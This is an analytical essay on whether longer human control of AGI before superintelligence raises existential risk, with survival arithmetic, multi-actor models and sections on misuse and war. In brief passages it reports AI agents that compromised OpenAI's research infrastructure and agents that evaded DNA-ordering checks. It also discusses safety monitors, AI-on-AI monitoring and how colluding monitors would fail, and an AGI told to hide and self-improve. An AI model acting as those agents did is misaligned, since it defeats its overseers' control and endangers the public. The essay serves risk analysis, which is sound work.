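# Does Longer Human Control of AGI before Superintelligence Raise or Lower Existential Risk?

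## What is the period between AGI and superintelligence, and what is human control of it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. If people build AGI first and superintelligence later, the period between them could last months or decades. Humans keep control during that period as long as they can direct, correct and stop the AI systems they have, and decide whether anyone builds more capable ones. Researchers who study existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) disagree about whether a longer period of human control would raise or lower that risk.

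The argument against a long interval is that people can use AGI to fight wars, design weapons or seize a government, and every extra year gives them another chance. Proponents of a long interval regard superintelligence as the larger danger, because people might never get to correct a badly built one. They argue that the extra years give people time for research, testing and better institutions before anyone builds it. The two arguments are compatible, so someone who accepts both still needs to know which effect is larger.

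"Existential" is a narrower word than "catastrophic". A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered and kept its long-run prospects, but a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be one even if it killed no one. Many of the things that could go wrong with AGI under human control would clearly be terrible, but it is doubtful that they would be existential, which makes the two cases hard to compare.

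### Where the interval begins and ends

Writers disagree about how capable AI must be to count as AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, requires only that it be as capable as humans on a wide variety of tasks. A system could meet McAleese's definition years before one meets the stricter definition, and Rendall and colleagues note that a few people think AGI has already arrived. The end of the period is also open to dispute, since McAleese uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and people could disagree about what "practically every" requires.

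A deeper problem is that AI skills develop unevenly. *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi's survey of AI news for Thanksgiving 2026, reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, for over a century one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also calls AI models "remarkably bad" at writing. If AGI arrives only when the weakest important skill reaches human level, the strongest skills may have been far beyond human level for years by then, and the interval is very short. If AGI is dated by the typical skill instead, the same history contains a long interval. Two people can therefore agree on what happened and when, but disagree about how long the interval was.

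Forecasts of the gap between AGI and superintelligence vary widely. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of machines able to do most human jobs, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Those answers predate current AI and deserve little weight as predictions, but forecasts still differ. Rendall and colleagues allow that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt. They also take seriously an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems in ever faster cycles and the gap closes quickly. They cite a 2023 expert survey in which more than half the respondents gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

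### Three kinds of human control

People use "human control" to mean at least three things. The first is oversight, in which humans watch what particular AI systems do, correct them and switch them off. The second is deployment control, the power to decide which systems go into use and on what terms, which today mostly belongs to companies. The third is political control, a society's power to decide through law or treaty whether anyone builds more capable systems.

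People can oversee AI, in a limited sense, while reviewing very little of what it does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's own figures for August 2026. About 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor analysed more than a billion of their decisions over the month and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed transcripts afterwards and passed around 50 cases a week to humans.

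Oversight can fail while deployment control holds, as happened in the summer of 2026 at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company discovered AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July it temporarily shut down the computing service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Oversight had failed, since the agents had got quite far with something nobody wanted, but the company kept deployment control because its staff could still stop training and did.

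Political control played little part in the pause. OpenAI says the pause followed from its own commitment, and argues that the law should require companies to report publicly on how far AI is automating AI research. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. The reverse is also conceivable, with a government banning more capable models while companies supervise the existing ones carelessly.

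Later in the same episode, OpenAI restricted one model without much slowing its AI development overall. On 7 August it put extra security restrictions on Astra, its strongest model at the time. In the following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class training fell by 59.2%, but OpenAI found that growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the decline.

### State risk and transition risk

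In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk by how they relate to time. State risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it grows with the time spent in that condition. McAleese gives nuclear war and asteroid strikes as examples. Step risk comes from a single risky move and spikes during the move or just after. Toby Ord calls this transition risk in *The Precipice* (2020), which is now the more common name.

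A family living in a house with faulty wiring faces a state risk, because each night brings a small chance of fire and the total risk grows the longer they live there. Having the house rewired is a transition risk, because an incompetent electrician might start a fire, but the family faces that danger only once. If a better electrician will be free next month, they have a reason to wait, but they have to weigh it against the risk of fire over thirty more nights.

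The interval between AGI and superintelligence is dangerous because rival states, companies and individuals have powerful AI, and small yearly risks accumulate over decades. Launching superintelligence carries a separate danger, called transition risk. Waiting doesn't reduce transition risk unless somebody uses the time, and otherwise it only prolongs the dangers of the interval. Anyone arguing for a long interval therefore has to explain what people will do during it and why that would make the launch safer.

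The analogy also assumes that a good rewiring ends the fire risk. A well-built superintelligence might not end the risks of war and misuse, in which case a society would gain less by hurrying.

The distinction between a transition and a dangerous state is also not perfectly clean. If AI improves in many small steps, there may be no single launch day, only a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and each carrying some risk of its own. The transition would then be spread over years, and would feel to the people living through it much like a dangerous state.

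### Three courses

"Longer human control" can mean either a longer interval before superintelligence or human control with no superintelligence at all. If the interval is short, superintelligence follows AGI within months or a few years, so the world spends little time exposed to state risk but makes the transition with whatever preparation it has. A longer interval adds years of state risk, and its supporters hope to use those years to make the transition safer. Human control without superintelligence avoids the transition but leaves humanity in the risky state permanently, unless people find another way to make that state safe.

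An argument about one course does not automatically apply to another. For example, small yearly risks add up to a large risk over a thousand years, which is a serious objection to staying at AGI forever but a much weaker one to waiting ten years.

The world could also end up on one of these courses without choosing it. The Decoder, a news site, describes three futures that Anthropic sketched in 2026: AI progress stalls, perhaps for lack of energy or chips; efficiency gains continue while humans keep setting the direction; or AI becomes fully self-improving. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, but it would give humanity a long or even permanent interval without a treaty or a decision by anyone.

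Human control of AI need not end when superintelligence arrives. It could last longer, because a superintelligent system might go on taking orders. Rendall and colleagues note that a state in command of such a system could impose itself on all the others, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control might itself become dominant. Humans would still be in charge in the first case, though most people may not like who those humans are. Control could also end before superintelligence exists, if people gave AGI systems authority that they could no longer take back, which some call a handover. Zvi describes a dispute of November 2026 over "Handoverism", in which critics accused Anthropic of planning such a handover. He thinks that the company has no plan, and that if people cannot build very powerful AI without handing it power or doing something even worse, then perhaps they should not build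 it.

### Why the length of the interval is a practical question now

All of this would be a matter for later generations if AI research still moved at the speed of human researchers, but AI companies have started to use AI for the research itself. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, and it means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked with full autonomy.

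OpenAI reported in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

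Both companies were measuring themselves. The nearest thing to an outside check came in November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of eleven weeks of work on Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main finding that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

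The number is less certain than it looks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, that it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express, but the models themselves improved only about twice as fast. This gap probably exists both because people overrate their own speed-up and because other parts of the research process hold progress back.

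On 10 November Anthropic went further, declaring that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which made the declaration "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on current ones. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic says it does not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

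A doubling is still some way from an intelligence explosion. The best statement of the difference is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Their basic model has two loops. Past progress in algorithms affects how easily researchers find the next improvement. Better algorithms also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Call the strength of the first loop *s*, meaning that a 1% advance in algorithms changes the rate of new discoveries by *s*%. Let *c* be the percentage gain in AI capability from a 1% advance in algorithms, and *r* the percentage gain in the discovery rate from 1% more capability. Progress accelerates by itself when

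*s* + (*c* × *r*) > 1.

Small differences in these values can determine whether growth speeds up or fizzles out. In an example with invented numbers, if *s* is 0.5, *c* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually fizzles out. If *r* is 0.7 instead, the total is 1.06 and growth speeds up. In traditional industries, *s* alone has been well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find. Even fully automating research would not guarantee an explosion in this model, since a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could weaken the loop.

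Cunningham and colleagues then make what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, measuring capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure is around 9%, and they add that it has been rising. METR's later finding does not contradict this, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing during the year METR studied, while the 15% threshold assumes that computing power has stopped growing.

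Experts disagree about where automated AI research will lead. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, records that some participants foresaw extreme risks and others a mundane extension of existing software tools. Evidence since then suggests that something unusual is happening, but does not show that it will lead to runaway progress. The length of the interval depends heavily on which side of the threshold the loop is on when AGI arrives. Below the threshold, years may pass between AGI and superintelligence even if nobody chooses to delay. Above it, if there is computing power to spare, the interval will be short unless someone intervenes. Rodriguez warns in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each new model then leaves less time to check it before it helps build the next. A long interval would therefore require someone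 with the power to stop the loop to decide to do so fairly early.

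## How do small yearly risks add up?

Anyone who stopped that loop would be choosing to live with AGI for longer. The case against doing so has four premises:

1. Each year in which humans control AGI carries some chance of an existential catastrophe (the yearly hazard).
2. The hazard does not fall fast enough to keep the total small.
3. A well-built superintelligence would end the hazard, or nearly end it.
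4. Waiting does not reduce the risk of launching superintelligence by more than the waiting itself adds.

If all four are true, a longer interval raises existential risk, but this conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them is dropped. Without the third, for instance, there may be no reason to launch superintelligence at all. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* argues that society should reduce its continuing risks early, but may want to put off indefinitely any dangerous transition that leaves those risks unchanged.

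### Who makes this argument

Several authors have made parts of the argument about the interval between AGI and superintelligence, but none seems to have made all of it. Bostrom comes closest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether to delay a risky operation. The patient's chance of dying each day is small, but the risk adds up as the delay grows. Bostrom also thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time AGI arrives, they are more likely to rise than fall, which is a reason to keep any wait after AGI short.

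Bostrom's numbers mostly measure each person's ordinary risk of dying, not existential risk. He starts from an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years, which means a 2.5% chance of death each year. That does not imply a 2.5% yearly chance that humanity dies out. He judges the timing by the interests of people now alive, and leaves the perspective that also counts future generations for later work. Someone could therefore accept his case for hurrying while thinking that existential risk is close to zero.

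Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) make a similar argument about technology in general in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Faster progress may raise the hazard for a while, but it also shortens the time people spend at each level of technology. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, worries about powerful AI that faithfully obeys its owners. He thinks humanity could survive with a handful of such systems under a few governments, "but not indefinitely". He includes some superintelligent systems, so his worry is also a reason to doubt that superintelligence would end the hazard.

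McAleese expects an aligned superintelligence to end these yearly risks, and he compares the risk a year of waiting adds with the risk it removes. He guesses that a year of alignment research would lower the risk of launching superintelligence by about one percentage point. He puts the yearly risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at only 0.003%, so on these figures a year of waiting removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. He thinks other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, could reverse this result. But the estimates he takes from Ord for those technologies total about 8% over this century, which averages less than 0.1% a year and is still far below the one-point reduction. The comparison is weak in that Ord's figures date from 2020 and do not describe a world full of AGI. Defending the accumulation argument requires showing that AGI makes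 these yearly risks many times larger.

Comparing percentage points is only a rough test of whether to wait. A good outcome requires humanity to survive the wait and the launch to then succeed, so the exact test multiplies the two chances. Suppose the yearly hazard is 2% and a launch today has a 70% chance of success. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success above 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or 71.4%. If a launch today has a 10% chance of success, waiting is worthwhile if it raises that chance above 10.2%. The lower the chance of success today, the smaller the improvement needed to justify another year.

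Some people expect much larger improvements than this. One commenter on *the problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks that a three-year window for working on near-human AGI would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely. If that meant a fall from 30% to 10%, the reduction would be much larger than the roughly 6% risk from three years at a 2% yearly hazard. This is one person's guess, but it shows how much people disagree about the fourth premise.

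### The survival formula

Write *h*₁ for the hazard in the first year, *h*₂ for the hazard in the second, and so on, where each is the chance of catastrophe in that year if none has happened before. The chance of surviving *T* years is

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*_T).

If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, which is very close to e^(−*hT*) when *h* is small. The cumulative risk is one minus that chance.

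If the existential risk is 2% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the cumulative risk is about 18%. Adding the yearly risks would give 20%, which is slightly too high because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived the years before it. Over fifty years, the cumulative risk is about 64% at 2% a year and about 5% at 0.1% a year.

| Yearly hazard | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
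|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 87% |

For waits of a few years, the size of the yearly risk matters much more than the fact that it accumulates. At 0.1% a year, waiting a decade adds about one percentage point of risk, which a modest improvement in the safety of the launch would offset. At 2% a year, it adds about 18 points, and the launch would have to become much safer to make up for that.

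*Survivorship curves and existential risk* gives the chance of survival over time *t* as e^(−*pλt*), where *λ* is how often disasters happen and *p* is the chance that a given disaster is terminal. The yearly hazard is therefore *pλ*. Suppose that powers armed with AGI fight a major war every 25 years on average, and that one such war in twenty permanently ruins civilisation. The yearly hazard is then 4% × 5%, or 0.2%. People can imagine the wars much more easily than they can estimate how many of them humanity would never recover from, and if they leave out the 5%, they will overstate the hazard twentyfold.

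People can also give cumulative figures too much weight. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher Thorstad points out that over a long enough period, almost any steady risk makes existential catastrophe nearly certain. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its risk below about two in a million per century. Thorstad prefers to state risk per period, partly because people can influence the risk in their own century far more than in distant ones. This is a reason to judge a ten-year wait by the risk in those ten years alone.

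### More than one actor

AGI will probably have more than one owner. If *n* actors each have a yearly chance *q* of causing catastrophe, and their failures are independent, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *q*)^(*nT*). Over twenty years, ten actors with a yearly risk of 0.2% each give a cumulative risk of 33%, compared with 4% for one such actor.

If AGI spreads, more actors will control it. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a model of this kind for technologies that could let a single person or group end a civilisation. With a constant number of actors, a civilisation might have a 50% chance of lasting 600 years. If the number of actors grows by 1% a year, the civilisation has the same chance of lasting about 190 years. AGI could spread much faster than 1% a year, in which case the number of actors may matter more than the length of the wait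 before superintelligence.

Some actors may be more dangerous than others. Nine actors at 0.05% and one at 1.55% produce the same 2% total as ten at 0.2%, but in the unequal group, disarming the most dangerous actor removes more than three-quarters of the risk. Herd thinks the worst actors matter most in any case, because ruthless people don't hesitate to order an attack the way decent people do.

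The 33% cumulative risk over twenty years assumes that the ten actors fail independently, each with a 0.2% chance per year. If they always fail together, perhaps because they all run copies of the same flawed system, there is only a 0.2% chance each year that any of them fails, and the cumulative risk drops to 4%. For rare failures, independence gives close to the highest possible cumulative risk, as long as each actor's own chance stays fixed.

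In an arms race, the yearly risk would grow with the number of AGI owners. Herd compares a world of many owners to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins, so each owner becomes more dangerous because the others exist. If the danger comes from conflicts between pairs of rivals, ten owners make 45 possible conflicts and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of owners roughly quadruples the yearly risk. One commenter replied that if attacking first worked so well, the first group with AGI could also use its lead to stop anyone else from getting it. Herd answered that such a move might succeed and still be bloody, and that the worst group might make it.

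Safeguards give less protection when their failures are correlated. Suppose either of two safeguards is enough to prevent a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. Both would fail in the same year about once in ten thousand years if they were independent, but could do so as often as once in a hundred years if they shared a weakness. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) relies on independence when it argues that AI can monitor AI. It says current models misbehave in ways related to their task, so a model doing the work and a model checking it are unlikely to conspire, and extra monitors make people more likely to notice a failure. Adding monitors would not help if the models did conspire.

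### Falling and rising hazards

Suppose the yearly risk starts at 2% and falls by a fifth every year, to 1.6%, then 1.28%. The yearly risks sum to ten percentage points over all time, and the cumulative risk is 9.6%. *Survival Strategies* (2008) gives the general rule that if each year's risk is a fraction *b* of the previous year's, surviving forever is as hard as surviving 1/(1 − *b*) years at the starting risk. Here *b* is 0.8, so surviving forever is as hard as surviving five years at 2%.

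Nearly all of that risk comes early. The total reaches 8.6% after ten years, and waiting another thousand years would add one percentage point. The accumulation argument therefore has some force at the start, but almost none against a society that has already waited a decade.

The hazard might well fall like this if people learn to live with AGI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development. In its model, a pause stops transition risk, while state risk continues but shrinks as safety knowledge grows. In one worked example, a year of research cuts the later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. If people could keep up that pace, even an endless pause would carry only about as much total risk as one year at the starting hazard.

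The yearly risk might not keep falling. Bostrom expects safety research to go very fast just after AGI arrives and then slow down as researchers run out of tractable problems. If learning to prevent war and misuse followed the same course, the yearly risk would drop at first and then level off, and from then on the cumulative risk would grow as it does under any constant yearly risk. Even if the yearly risk keeps falling, it may fall too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If it is 2% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on, the yearly risks have no finite sum and catastrophe is certain in the end, although the cumulative risk is 10% after a century and only 14% after a thousand years.

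The hazard could also rise. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a world run by advanced AI that does nothing to reduce existential risks. In one version of its model, the hazard grows with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential economic growth adds the same amount to the hazard every year. For illustration, a hazard that starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year gives a cumulative risk of 5% after ten years, 19% after twenty and 73% after fifty. The tenth year of waiting is then ten times as dangerous as the first, so a short wait can be sensible even if a long one is far too dangerous.

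### Uncertain hazards

Nobody knows the hazard of a world with AGI. Putting an average of the plausible values into the formula gives the right answer for one year, but the result can be badly wrong for fifty.

Whenever people are unsure about a lasting hazard, using its average overstates the cumulative risk. Suppose the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 4% and never changes. The chance of surviving fifty years is 100% in the first case and 13% in the second, so the overall chance is 56%. Using the average hazard of 2% gives only 36% (0.98 to the fiftieth power), because that calculation ignores the correlation between years, in which one safe year means all the others are safe too.

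Accounting for uncertainty about the yearly risk makes little difference over a short wait, raising the chance of surviving ten years from 82% to 83%. This uncertainty weakens the argument that a fifty-year interval would almost certainly end in disaster, but it hardly affects the argument against waiting a decade.

Waiting also provides some evidence about which world we are in. After ten years without catastrophe, the average hazard in this example falls from 2% to 1.6%, and after fifty to about 0.5%, even though nothing has become safer. Survival is fairly weak evidence, because people in the dangerous world would also see no catastrophe until one happened. Near misses, or the lack of them, would probably be stronger evidence.

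### Danger only on entry

Some dangers might come from entering the interval rather than staying in it. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* imagined that growth stopped for a thousand years. As the commenter read the model, the hazard would stay level and the chance of extinction would keep rising. But the commenter's intuition was that the hazard would fall to nearly zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies.

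If the risk from AGI comes entirely from its arrival, it does not accumulate over the years of human control. For example, AGI's arrival might set off a scramble for military advantage that has a 5% chance of ruining civilisation, with no further risk to those who come through it. The total risk would then be 5% whether human control lasted one year or fifty. Anyone deciding how long to wait before building superintelligence would already have run that risk, so hurrying would not reduce it.

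The danger probably wouldn't stop so neatly. Nuclear weapons were still dangerous after the world had got used to them. Even if AI stopped advancing, scientists would keep inventing things with AGI's help. Each invention might be risky only when it first appeared, but a steady stream of them would act much like a yearly hazard. For the danger to stop as the commenter suggests, people would have to halt much more than AI.

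### Repeated launches

Supporters of a long interval face the same arithmetic if they plan to keep releasing better models during it. If each of twenty successive models has an independent 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the cumulative risk is about 18%, the same as ten years at a 2% yearly risk. Spreading the releases over forty years instead of two doesn't change that figure unless the extra time makes each model safer.

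The equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* also make transition risk proportional to the speed at which capability rises. Going twice as fast doubles that risk at each moment but halves the time it lasts, so total transition risk does not change. Going slowly adds to state risk, so it lowers overall risk only if people learn enough about safety on the way.

How much small risks add up depends on how each AI model affects the next. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats successive AI systems as one continuous process, in which AI increasingly does the work of building AI. According to the essay, misalignment probably wouldn't stay exactly level but would either grow or shrink. If the first of twenty launches has a 1% risk, the total risk is about 5% when each later launch has a fifth less risk than the one before, and 44% when each has a tenth more. The essay is optimistic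 that developers can make misalignment shrink through investment and good execution, without new discoveries, but says this "remains to be seen".

The total risk also depends on the capability level at which development stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes in its baseline that AI development without any pacing has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In that baseline, three-quarters of the underlying hazard comes in the second half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months at full speed. Stopping halfway through the range would reduce the risk from development to about 29%, not counting any risk from staying at that level. This uneven distribution of hazard is plausible, and if it is correct, ten years with early AGI could be safer than one year with something just short of superintelligence.

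## What could go wrong while humans control AGI?

The safety of a decade with early AGI depends on what the AGI's owners do with it. AI systems might also act outside their authority, but even if every AGI did what its owner told it to do, five dangers would remain. AGI could spread to many rival owners. It could help someone kill enormous numbers of people. States could go to war over it, and a few people could use it to seize power. People could also gradually lose their influence over a society that no longer needed their work.

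The yearly hazard in the survival formula is roughly the sum of these five risks, which don't all rise and fall at the same time. War, for example, may be most likely in the first few years, when people have barely begun to lose influence.

### Spread to many owners

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd expects the people who run AGI projects to build AGI that follows orders, partly because he thinks that is easier than giving it good values of its own, and partly because people in charge like power and prefer their own values to other people's. The first group to succeed could try to stop everyone else from building AGI, which AI safety researchers call a pivotal act. Herd doubts that it would try, at least if AI were improving fairly slowly. An early AGI would have to hack into rival projects to sabotage them and then watch for new ones. That could fail or lead to nuclear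 war, and the people in charge might not have the nerve to order it.

If nobody stops AGI from spreading, more and more people will own one that can improve itself. Any owner can tell their AGI to hide, build factories run by robots, use them to make itself more intelligent, and develop weapons until it has one that will win. Herd thinks whoever does this first will probably win, because setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one.

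One of Herd's commenters objected that if a first strike would win, the first group could use the same advantage to stop AGI from spreading. The commenter added that if prevention is too hard, an attacker could beat every existing rival and still lose its position to the next AGI somebody builds. Herd's argument seems to work only if prevention is hard for the first group but easy for a later attacker.

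Herd conceded that the same abilities would serve both purposes. He worries that decent people would put off dangerous preventive action until it would cause even more bloodshed. He later added to the post that the first groups with AGI will probably try to stop its spread after all, even at some risk.

The commenter's logic looks sound, but it only shows what the first group could do. Another commenter gave reasons to think the group wouldn't act. Sabotage on that scale is illegal, AI companies show no sign of planning it, and the United States never blocked the Soviet atomic bomb project, although doing so might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly.

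The danger of having many AGI owners depends largely on which weapons AGI makes possible. Herd cites an analysis by Eli Tyre, who thinks someone needs to act pre-emptively if the decisive weapons favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if people can develop and use them cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks both conditions are quite likely to hold, because attackers will search for a weapon that meets them and need only one. Without such a weapon, a world of many AGI owners looks more like today's world of nuclear powers, which Herd himself offers as a counterexample. The nuclear standoff has held so far, but it involves only nine countries.

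An owner who orders an AGI to hide and make itself far more intelligent is launching a superintelligence in secret, probably with very little testing. Much of the danger Herd describes is therefore transition risk. His argument is a good reason to think that a long interval before superintelligence would be hard to maintain, since any one owner could end it. It is weaker evidence that AGI would be very dangerous if it stayed at the same level, for instance because only a few supervised data centres had enough computing power to improve it.

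If the number of owners grows over time, the danger should grow too. Another commenter suggested that owners who expected a fair share of a fast-growing economy would have less reason to attack, and Herd agreed that this might keep the peace among a few owners. He thought it wouldn't work forever, because AGI would eventually reach "teenagers and other malcontents". He therefore wants a temporary period of human control. He hopes the first owners will agree on a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits, work out how to give AI good values, and then launch a superintelligence before someone ruthless gets control.

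### Mass-casualty misuse

Even if only a few companies own AGI, millions of people may use it. Today very few people know how to make a dangerous virus, and hardly any of them want to. AGI could give that knowledge to people who do. Researchers worry more about biological weapons than most other weapons, because a virus spreads by itself and a small group could start an outbreak that kills millions.

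The best evidence on whether AI gives beginners this kind of skill is a randomised laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence.

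The researchers gave the participants goals but no training or instructions. The participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

To succeed, participants had to complete three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but a gap at least that large would turn up about 6% of the time if AI made no difference. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That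 interval ranges from lowering the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

This result does not rule out that AI helps. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's results are also hard to apply to real attackers because some of its other features could overstate the risk and others could understate it. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up, obtain the materials and join the separate steps together. But the AI group had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of them never showed the models a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and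 colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

Studies of computer work have found much larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the human trials, including two from 2024 in which AI made no significant difference. But in a 2026 study of 57 beginners, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that also covers that study, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

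The AI developer Reflection describes a more recent trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The trial compared Reflection's model Beam with a rival, Kimi K3, as an assistant to beginners planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and involved no laboratory work. Reflection concludes that neither model gives beginners material help, but acknowledges that the sample was small, one result was a significant outlier, and the study was not statistically significant. Such a trial can't rule out much, and Reflection has only begun to run laboratory trials for more capable models.

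The physical work was an obstacle in 2025, but robots may remove it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that need both biology and programming, and reports that the leading models match or exceed human experts. In a real laboratory, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that a robot used to assemble DNA. Someone with access to such equipment might not need the manual skills that Hong's participants struggled to learn. AGI would presumably also make fewer of the mistakes that held them back, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments.

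Even so, ending civilisation would take much more than making a virus. The virus would have to both spread widely and kill most of the people it infects, and survivors in remote or well-protected places might still rebuild. Defenders would have AGI too, and could use it to detect outbreaks and design vaccines. But today's safeguards may fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have done better than the median expert at evading the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA.

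The yearly danger probably rises at first, as more people get access to AGI and laboratories become more automated. Vaccine factories, better ventilation and disease monitoring take years to build, even if AGI designs them quickly. The danger could then fall as these defences grow, especially if AI stopped improving and gave attackers no further help. If AI keeps improving throughout the period of human control, attackers might stay ahead.

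### War between states

A government might start a war because it feared what another government's AGI would soon be able to do. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race to build AI could lead to war. Military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which may tempt some of them to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several countries have promised not to do this, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and a weaker state that is falling behind might find the idea attractive.

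States also can't measure the abilities of each other's AI the way they can count missiles, so two governments could look at the same situation and both expect to win. One might not know, for example, that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

The most dangerous situation is one where a state expects its rival to pull permanently ahead. AI might be able to find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a country relies on to strike back after a nuclear attack, and a government that expected to lose them might attack first. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find these weapons. But they point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack.

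AGI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that it might monitor arms control agreements, reduce scarcity and misjudge opponents less often than people do. It might even let states make promises they couldn't break.

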